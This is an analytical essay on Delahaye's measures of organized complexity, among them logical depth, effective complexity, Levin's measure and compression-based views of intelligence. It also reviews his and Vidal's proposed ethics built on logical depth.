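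The Thue–Morse sequence seems to be in the wrong class. It starts with 0 and grows by repeatedly appending a copy of itself with zeros and ones swapped, which gives 01, then 0110, then 01101001. A short program can generate it in time proportional to the length of the output, which is hardly slower than printing zeros. The digits of π are a better example of depth, but how deep they are depends on how much longer than the minimal program a program may be. The 200-character program by Gibbons needs at least about n² steps for n digits, while longer programs that multiply large numbers more efficiently need far fewer.

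The evidence that cells and cities are deep is indirect. Delahaye argues that they bear the marks of a long history, and Bennett likewise thought that a long evolution was the most probable explanation of a DNA sequence. But a long history isn't enough to make an object deep. Bennett's counterexample is the Sun, which is billions of years old but whose turbulence probably erases most details of its past fairly quickly. For a genome to be deep, a program that reconstructs its evolution would have to be shorter than any program that produces the sequence quickly. The reconstruction program would have to list every evolutionary accident that left a trace in the sequence. Bennett expects that replacing these accidents with the output of a pseudorandom generator would leave the depth of living things about the same. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it for a real genome.

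It would also be very hard to check. Bennett notes that one can prove that a deep object is deep, though only with exponential effort, but can't prove that a shallow object is shallow. That would require showing that some fast program is incompressible, and Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs of this kind for long programs.

Delahaye admits in *Mesurer la complexité des objets numériques* that not everyone accepts the case for logical depth. Okamoto finds no agreed measure of organized complexity. He requires a measure to be computable, which logical depth is not, and to apply to probability distributions as well as single strings. He instead proposes a measure based on circuit size.

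### Sophistication and effective complexity

Other researchers measure a string's organization by the length of the part of its minimal program that describes structure. Delahaye explains their idea with a short string of doubled bits, 001111000000110011000011001111. Its minimal program has the form "print, doubling each digit, 011000101001011". The instruction to double each digit describes the string's structure, and the digits that follow are the random part. Moshe Koppel and Henri Atlan's sophistication and Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's effective complexity are slightly different versions of this measure.

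Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, define effective complexity precisely. They treat a theory of s as a probability distribution for which s is a typical outcome. A theory is good if its complexity plus its entropy is hardly more than K(s). The effective complexity of s is the complexity of the simplest good theory.

The billion-bit string s of doubled coin tosses has a K(s) of about 500 million bits. A theory that only requires every bit to occur twice is good, because it has an entropy of 500 million bits and takes very few bits to state. A theory that allows every billion-bit string is even simpler, but its entropy of a billion bits is too high. A theory that allows only s has no entropy but is 500 million bits long. The effective complexity is therefore the length of the doubling rule, perhaps a hundred bits. The string is also shallow,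 since doubling bits is quick.

A billion digits of π have high logical depth, because they take a long calculation, but low effective complexity. The effective complexity of a string can't be much higher than its Kolmogorov complexity, so for these digits it is below about 2,000 bits. Depth is the better measure if a short rule can generate a great deal of organization, as Delahaye believes. Someone who thinks of organization as the number of independent rules an object follows would prefer effective complexity.

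Ay and colleagues prove a connection in one direction. Let C(s) be the complexity of s for ordinary programs, and K the version for self-delimiting programs. Choose any increasing computable function f. If the effective complexity of s exceeds

$$K(C(s)) + \text{constant}$$

then $P_b(s)$ is greater than f(C(s)). The constant depends on b and f but not on s. The theorem also requires s to be "well-behaved", which means that K(s) is close to C(s) + K(C(s)), as it is for most strings. The threshold is low, because C(s) is just a number. For a string of a billion bits it has at most about 30 binary digits, and making them self-delimiting adds only a few more.

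To see why, suppose that s has a nearly minimal program that finishes within the time allowed by f. Consider the theory that s is one of the strings with a program that short and that fast, all equally likely. Stating this theory requires only C(s), b and f, and it turns out to be a good theory, so the effective complexity of s can't exceed the threshold.

Delahaye's summary in Pour la Science is that high effective complexity always implies great depth, and that this confirms Bennett's definition. In the article he published four months later, the confirmation is only indirect. The summary has the direction of the implication right, but it omits the condition that s be well-behaved and doesn't mention how extreme the theorem is. Since f can be a tower of exponents, a string above the threshold is so deep that no physical process could have computed it in the lifetime of the universe. By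 the slow growth law, natural processes would be very unlikely to produce such a string, at least if they can be modelled as computations with random events. Cells and cities presumably fall below the threshold, where depth can be arbitrarily small, so the theorem is little help in showing that they are deep.

### Ranking images by decompression time

Delahaye also tried to measure depth with Hector Zenil and Cédric Gaucherel. They treated an image's compressed file as an approximation to the image's minimal program, so that its decompression time would approximate P(s). Delahaye's column shows the result for seven images of the same format. From the smallest compressed file to the largest, they were an all-black image, a manuscript page, a periodic grid, a Peano curve (a line that winds through a whole square), an irregular pattern with two axes of symmetry, a microprocessor and an image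 of random pixels.

When they ranked the same images by decompression time, the random image moved from last place to near the front, and the microprocessor came last. The Peano curve still ranked above the grid, while the manuscript and the symmetrical pattern swapped places. This is roughly the order one would expect for organized complexity, but the test used only seven images, and expectation is an informal standard.

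A more serious problem is that the ranking depends on the compressor. Decompression programs are designed to be fast, so they can't carry out the long calculations that make an object deep. An image made from the binary digits of π, which ordinary compressors can't shorten, would have ranked with the random one. Zenil himself argues in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) that popular compressors mostly detect repetitions and so estimate entropy more than Kolmogorov complexity. Delahaye says the experiment really measures the running time of the shortest program, but in a later paper he, Zenil and others describe it only as an application "inspired by" logical depth, which seems more accurate.

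### Running trillions of small machines

That later paper, *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012), tests short strings without a compressor. There are about 26.6 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols. The researchers reduced the number they had to run to about 9.66 trillion by exploiting symmetries and leaving out machines that obviously never halt. They started each one on a blank tape and stopped it after 500 steps if it hadn't halted.

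They estimated K(s) from how often the machines produced s. This relies on Leonid Levin's coding theorem, by which K(s) differs by at most a constant from $-\log_2 m(s)$, where m(s) is the probability that a universal machine outputs s when coin tosses supply its program. If one in 1,024 halting machines produces a string, its estimated complexity is therefore 10 bits. For depth, they used a random sample of 2.8 trillion machines, which produced 99,584 different strings. For each string, they recorded the shortest running time among the machines that produced it with the fewest instructions.

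The correlation between estimated complexity and depth was 0.41, but it fell to −0.06 once the authors controlled for string length. Estimated complexity and the number of instructions, which should agree, had a correlation of 0.81 after the same correction. The authors conclude that complexity and depth are independent, as the theory predicts. The result fits that conclusion, but the correlation would also be near zero if the running times were a poor measure of depth.

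One of their own examples suggests that this may be so. The string 0011110001011 has the highest estimated complexity of all, 39.06 bits, and took only 29 steps. But the string that repeats 10 twenty times and ends in 1 took 441 steps, and only 710 strings took longer. Delahaye reports that simple strings, such as ten zeros, were shallow in this experiment, but this periodic string is simple and was among the deepest. This is probably because a machine with five states cannot easily count to twenty and has to move back and forth along the tape. In an ordinary programming language, a short loop can produce the same string.

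The limit of 500 steps is another problem because it excludes slow machines, and the strings that only slow machines produce would be the deepest. One known five-state machine runs for 47,176,870 steps before it halts. The limit hardly affects the frequencies, however, since only 50 of 12.3 billion random machines tested halted between step 500 and step 5,000.

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, criticizes the complexity estimates mainly because the method ignores the constant in the coding theorem. The theorem's proof uses a complicated decoding machine, and he puts the constant at well over 100 bits. He describes the measured complexities as below about 20 bits. They actually go up to 39, but the constant would be much larger than those values too. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), the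 fullest account of the method, covers every string shorter than 12 bits and offers statistical evidence that the results are robust. Vitányi considers the method suggestive but impossible to prove correct.

He also points out that some universal machines violate the invariance theorem. For example, a machine that accepts a program only if it is written twice doubles the complexity of every string. Zenil replies that such machines are artificial, and that nobody knows whether they result from any natural choice of computing model. This reasonably answers the point about machines, but the constant is a problem even on a well-chosen machine, and Zenil concedes that the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that estimates converge quickly. The constant doesn't directly affect the depth figures, because they don't rely on the coding theorem, but they do depend on the choice of machine. The 441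 steps for a periodic string are an example.

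## Intelligence, scientific knowledge and value

Levin's measure, with which Delahaye and his colleagues estimated the complexity of short strings, has a larger role in *La complexité mesurée*. There Delahaye uses it to explain why we can predict anything at all and how scientists choose between theories. The measure gives a string s the probability

$$m(s) = \frac{1}{2^{K(s)}}$$

so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability. (K has to be the version for self-delimiting programs, since otherwise the probabilities would add up to infinity.)

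The argument starts from regularities in computer memories. Long stretches hold only zeros because nobody has used them yet, neighbouring pixels in a picture tend to have similar colors, and some groups of letters, such as "grzy", hardly ever occur. Physical objects also have symmetries and repetitions. By the counting argument, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Most files can be shortened by far more, so they don't come from a uniform distribution, in which all strings of the same length are equally likely.

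That much is sound, but in a box in the article Delahaye goes on to conclude that files are distributed according to Levin's measure, which isn't justified. Countless other distributions also produce compressible files. For example, a file of flips from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time can be compressed to about 47% of its length. Delahaye is more careful in the main text, where he calls the view unprovable and proposes Levin's measure as probably the best model for data when we have no precise information about their origin.

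The proposal assumes that a program is first drawn at random, with short programs more likely than long ones, and that this program then produces the object we observe. Forty zeros in a row are common in such a world because many short programs print them. Delahaye asks whether the universe might be one great calculation. He admits that this is debatable, but thinks that even if it is only roughly true, it describes the world better than the assumption of total disorder does.

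A better defence of Levin's measure doesn't need the world to compute anything. Suppose the data follow some law P, and a program can calculate its probabilities. As with Shannon's codes for letters, one can give a string of probability P(s) a code of about $\log_2(1/P(s))$ bits. This code and a program for P together make a program for s, so K(s) is at most the sum of their lengths, plus a constant c. Therefore

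$$m(s) \ge 2^{-K(P)-c}\,P(s)$$

Levin's measure gives every string at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, whatever the law is. The fraction may be tiny, but it doesn't shrink as the data grow, so enough data will outweigh it. This is a good reason to start from Levin's measure when one knows nothing else. It also means that the measure works nearly as well for a biased coin, so compressible data are poor evidence that the world is a computer.

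### Betting on the next digit

Delahaye applies the measure to a bet. An experiment has given the results 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and we must bet on the next one knowing nothing else about the experiment. Almost everyone would choose 1. A critic could object that the two possible sequences of twelve digits are equally likely, at one in 4,096 each, so we have no reason to prefer either.

Delahaye replies that the critic assumes a uniform distribution without justifying it. That assumption would be correct for a fair coin, but nobody said the results came from one. The objection would also apply after a million alternations, and it would mean billions of years of sunrises are no reason to expect another tomorrow. Under Levin's measure, the sequence that ends in 1 is more probable because it has a shorter description.

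The formula for m(s) doesn't quite support the point about the Sun, however. A short instruction, "change the last digit", turns either sequence into the other, so their complexities can't differ by more than the length of that instruction. If it takes 20 bits, the odds in favour of 1 never exceed about a million to one, however long the alternation has lasted. Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction avoids this limit because it uses the probability that a random program's output *begins* with the observed digits. Some short program alternates forever, so the probability of unbroken alternation never falls below the probability of that program. The alternation can break for the first time at only one place, so the probabilities of all the possible places add up to at most 1 and must shrink towards zero. The probability that the next digit continues the alternation therefore approaches 1.

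This holds for every universal language, but the number of digits needed depends on the language. A constant added to K becomes a factor in m, so 1,000 extra bits divide a probability by $2^{1000}$. With only twelve digits, a suitably chosen language would reverse the bet, just as it can make any short string simple. So the theory can't justify betting on 1 after eleven results unless one has a reason to prefer ordinary languages.

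Delahaye extends the argument from bets to science, following Walter Kirchherr, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. In the fourteenth century, William of Occam wanted theologians to use only the concepts their reasoning needed. In the algorithmic version of his razor, scientists keep the hypotheses compatible with the data and prefer those with the shortest programs. This gives "simple" a definite meaning, though many people had considered it a matter of taste.

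No scientist can apply this rule exactly, because m(s), like K(s), is uncomputable. Chaitin's theorem also rules out proving that a long theory is the shortest possible. Scientists can still compare theories already proposed. Delahaye claims only that we unknowingly use Levin's measure "or something like it". Psychologists have begun to study how well people perceive randomness and complexity, and how this ability changes with age. *La psychologie de la complexité* (Delahaye, 2019) describes their experiments.

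The argument doesn't solve David Hume's eighteenth-century problem of induction. Past data have been compressible, but that is a reason to expect compressible data tomorrow only if one already assumes that patterns will continue. Delahaye does establish that the critic who bets at even odds also makes an assumption, and a less plausible one.

### Quicksort and the worst case

Delahaye's other evidence for Levin's measure comes from sorting. Quicksort, which Tony Hoare published in 1962, can sort a pile of numbered cards. One takes the first card as a pivot, puts the lower cards to its left and the higher ones to its right, and repeats this with each new pile until only single cards are left. In Delahaye's example with eight cards, the three rounds take 7, 5 and 2 comparisons, or 14 in all.

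The method is slowest when the cards are already in order. Every pivot is then the lowest card of its pile, so the pile shrinks by only one card each time, and eight cards take 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 comparisons. For 1,000 cards it takes 499,500, while the average over all possible orders is only about 11,000. The number of comparisons for n cards grows like n² in the worst case and like n log n on average.

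Programmers know from experience that quicksort's worst case matters, because the lists they have to sort are often nearly sorted already. Delahaye explains that the usual average makes this case seem negligible because it gives every order the same weight, although some orders are more common than others in real data. Li and Vitányi calculated the average with Levin's measure as the weighting and got essentially n², as in the worst case. Their general theorem, which Delahaye sums up as "the worst is (almost) certain", is that any algorithm's average running time under Levin's measure is essentially its worst-case running time.

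The proof uses a short program that finds the worst input of size n by running the algorithm on all inputs of that size and keeping the slowest. The worst input therefore has low complexity, and its share of the total weight doesn't shrink as n grows.

But "essentially" allows for a constant factor, which can be large. If the program that finds the worst input takes 20 bits besides n, that input has a share of about one in a million. The proof then guarantees only that the average is at least a millionth of the worst case, which for 1,000 cards is less than one comparison. Sorted lists have an even simpler description, so their share is probably larger. Another, more ordinary reason programmers meet them so often is that people add new entries to lists they have already sorted.

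Delahaye concludes that one shouldn't use quicksort. That goes too far, because choosing each pivot at random makes the expected number of comparisons about n log n for every list, including sorted ones.

The simplex method is a harder case for his view of real data. It is a standard way to find the best plan under linear constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty found problems on which it takes exponentially many steps. These problems are easy to describe, so they have a large weight under Levin's measure. Yet the method is usually fast on the problems that companies need to solve. Real data are evidently not uniformly distributed, but they don't seem to follow Levin's measure very closely either.

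### Compression and intelligence

If good predictions come from short descriptions, a program that finds short descriptions does part of what we call thinking. In his 2013 article on measuring complexity, Delahaye describes compression programs as "small intelligent machines" that search for regularities. Because K(s) is uncomputable, no algorithm can find them all, so he expects compressors to keep improving without limit.

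The compressors in everyday use have little intelligence, since they fail to detect the rule behind the digits of π. Compression is a better candidate for a measure of intelligence if one counts the different kinds of regularity a program can detect.

Two computer scientists, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defined machine intelligence with similar ingredients. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, Legg and Hutter describe it informally as a general ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reached their formal version by collecting experts' definitions of human intelligence and extracting what these had in common. The intelligence of an agent π (here a name, not the number) is

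$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights are again Levin's measure. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one with 20 bits, so agents that apply Occam's razor score higher on average.

This definition has the same problems as Levin's measure. It is uncomputable, and a suitable choice of universal language can give almost any environment a large weight. The definition also requires more than compression, because an agent has to act on its predictions, and finding every regularity in a chess manual does not involve choosing a move.

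Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a concrete example of the link between prediction and compression. Delahaye (2024), in *Derrière les modèles massifs de langage*, writes that a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, "compress and store" the information in its training texts. By his figures, the largest version of the model Llama 2 has 65 billion parameters for 2,000 billion words of training text, or about one parameter for every 30 words.

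Unlike a zip file, the model's parameters alone can't reproduce the texts exactly, but its predictions can be used to build an exact code. In Delahaye's example, a model that has to continue "The cat is playing with a" gives "ball" a probability of 50% and "rocket" 0.2%. A code matched to these probabilities would use one bit for "ball" and about nine for "rocket". The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to store the text. The error that developers usually try to reduce in training is this number of bits, apart from the choice of unit.

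A system can score well without having discovered some simple rules. In *IA connexionniste et IA symbolique*, Delahaye (2025) reports that he asked ChatGPT on 23 July 2025 to multiply 1,234 by 567. It answered 700,578. When he objected, it gave 700,878, which was further from the correct answer, 699,678. He also cites a test in which John Loeber, an AI engineer, asked GPT-4 to add lists of 2 to 24 random numbers between 1 and 100, with 20 attempts at each length. Beyond eight numbers, the share of correct answers dropped and soon reached zero.

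Delahaye concludes that these models absorb the statistics of texts without extracting the general algorithms of arithmetic. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, they missed a very short program, since a few lines of code can generate all 8.1 million products of a four-digit and a three-digit number. But multiplication is so rare in ordinary text that a model that does it badly compresses the text almost as well as one that does it correctly. Training for compression therefore favours common regularities over rare ones, even when the rare ones are simple.

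The tests are weak evidence about language models in general. Delahaye asked one question on a free website, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models are far better at mathematics. He notes that some specially trained models could already multiply numbers of up to about ten digits correctly, often after a sudden jump in ability, and that Claude and Gemini used an outside tool for such calculations. He considered it an open question whether neural networks could master arithmetic on their own.

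### Knowledge as stored computation

Delahaye describes induction as finding short programs, and the accumulation of knowledge as running them and keeping the results. He developed his account of accumulation with the philosopher Clément Vidal for big history, a field that treats everything from the Big Bang to modern societies as one story of growing complexity.

Big historians usually measure the growth of complexity by the energy that flows through a system per second and per gram. In *Organized Complexity*, Delahaye and Vidal (2016) object that the same amount of energy can produce much structure or little. A compact disc player computes much less per unit of energy than a laptop, and each new generation of processors needs less energy for the same calculation. They propose logical depth, Bennett's measure of the computation an object contains, to complement the energy measure.

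In their view, organized complexity grows where a process computes, stores the results and uses them in further computations. Before life, the universe computed but stored almost nothing. Hydrogen atoms, for example, are all alike and carry no trace of their past. RNA and DNA were the turning point because they let evolution build on earlier structures. Nervous systems, language, writing and computers each added a new way to store and process information. According to a study they cite, the major transitions came at longer and longer intervals from the Big Bang to the origin of life, and have come faster since.

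This acceleration is consistent with the slow growth law, by which fast processes can't make shallow things deep. The law limits growth in depth per step of computation, not per year, and a civilization with computers carries out far more steps in a year than one without.

Delahaye and Vidal also have to assume that objects are likely to come from short programs, which is the assumption behind Levin's measure. In *Qu’est-ce qu’un objet complexe ?*, Delahaye (2013) writes that Bennett's idea makes sense if one accepts that a structured object is much more likely to come from a long process with a simple definition than from a brief stroke of luck.

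It is harder to say what counts as a computation in nature. Delahaye and Vidal concede that nobody has yet linked depth to physics satisfactorily, partly because it is unclear how finely to divide a physical process into steps. Without such a link, we can't calculate the depth of a genome or a library, so the account is for now a description of history rather than a theory that historical data could refute. Simulations are more promising. The ecologist Cédric Gaucherel compared Darwinian evolution with a Lamarckian version, in which organisms pass on acquired traits, by looking for the shortest program that models each system and measuring how long it takes to run.

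### An ethics of organized complexity

According to the 2016 paper, burning a library is unethical because it contains the work of many brains. The idea goes back to the leaflet for Delahaye's 2006 INRA lecture, which ends by suggesting that a theory of organized complexity might make it possible to formulate abstract ethical principles based on a value more universal than humanity or life.

Vidal and Delahaye carry out this plan in *Universal Ethics* (2019). They want an ethics that any agent capable of valuing things could adopt, whether human, robot, software or extraterrestrial, and that could assign a value to any object. Its basic value is organized complexity, which they measure by logical depth. Information as such has no value for them. A program that needs a random string would work just as well with a different one, so nothing is lost if someone deletes the first.

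They derive imperatives to preserve organized complexity, to increase it, and to promote whatever preserves and increases it. The last can be applied repeatedly. For example, a mathematician proves a theorem, writes a book so that the theorem doesn't disappear, helps to found a library for such books, and supports a government that pays for libraries. A library's alarm system is simple, but it has value because of what it protects.

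Many familiar judgments follow from this. Killing people is wrong, works of art deserve protection, and the last members of a species matter more than members of a common one. On this view, science also has value, and theories rank by the well-informed effort it took to develop them.

That ranking fits poorly with logical depth. In Delahaye's account of science, the ideal theory is the shortest program that reproduces the data. Such a program is incompressible, because a shorter program for it would also be a shorter way to produce the data. Incompressible strings are shallow, so a perfect theory would have almost no depth, even if it took years to find. Delahaye and Vidal explained in 2016 that depth measures the time the short program takes to produce the object, not the time spent finding the program. Theories could still have value under the third imperative, because people use them to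 create deep things.

#### Copies

Two identical books together are hardly deeper than one, since a program can print the second as a copy of the first. Vidal and Delahaye therefore consider it less serious to destroy one of a hundred copies than the last one. How much less serious depends on how one combines value across people, countries or planets. They list five quantities one could maximize: the depth of everything taken together, the sum of the separate depths, the lowest depth, the highest, or the product.

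The five methods give different answers. Suppose that two regions could have depths of 10 and 10, or of 1 and 30. The sum and the highest value are greater for the unequal option (31 against 20, and 30 against 10), while the lowest value and the product are greater for the equal one (10 against 1, and 100 against 30). The depth of the whole depends on how much the regions have in common. The authors don't choose among the five, and point out that an ethics based on happiness faces the same choice. That is true, but for copies the result depends almost entirely on the choice. Deleting one of two identical software agents barely reduces the depth of the whole but halves the sum.

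Each human has a unique mixture of genes and experience, so no one is a copy of anyone else. Taken strictly, though, the theory gives a genius more value than an average person. Vidal and Delahaye accept that this seems to follow, but answer that equal rights are the solution most compatible with democracy, and therefore with the efficiency of society as a whole. This argument justifies equality by its usefulness, so a more efficient arrangement could in principle replace it.

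#### Suffering

The authors treat pleasure and pain as secondary. Both evolved to keep organisms alive and reproducing, and so to preserve their complexity. In their view, happiness is worth promoting because stress reduces fertility and happy people tend to develop their abilities and relationships. Likewise, hurting someone is wrong because it makes them less effective and damages their structure.

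This explanation covers most suffering but not all. An hour of severe pain that leaves no lasting damage destroys very little structure, and if the victim is an animal of a common species, the ethics provides few other grounds for objecting. Anyone who thinks pain is bad in itself will find the explanation incomplete, and the paper's only argument against that view is its account of why pain evolved.

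Delahaye and Vidal noted in 2016 that a body has almost the same depth just after death as just before, because depth reflects an object's history. The first imperative therefore can't fully explain what is wrong with killing. A full explanation also has to include the decay that follows and everything the person would still have learned and made.

#### Deep but harmful things

A murderer's body and brain are as deep as anyone else's. Vidal and Delahaye consider whether this makes a murderer good, and answer that one has to apply all three imperatives together, to society as well as to the individual. The murderer has destroyed a deep object and may destroy more, so society can't leave them free, but executing them would destroy another. They think modern societies generally look for solutions that preserve both the individual and society.

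They treat dictatorships in the same way. If totalitarian societies were better at preserving and creating complexity at all levels, they write, we should prefer them. They believe democracies do this better, because they are more favourable to diversity, art and science. Their case for democracy thus depends on a factual claim about complexity. Someone who rejects dictatorship because of what it does to its victims would not want the case for democracy to depend on that claim.

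They remark that a lethal weapon may be expensive but will rarely have much ethical value. But a guided missile contains microprocessors, which they list among the deep objects that deserve protection. To condemn the missile, they would have to weigh its depth against the depth of what it might destroy or defend, and nobody can yet measure either.
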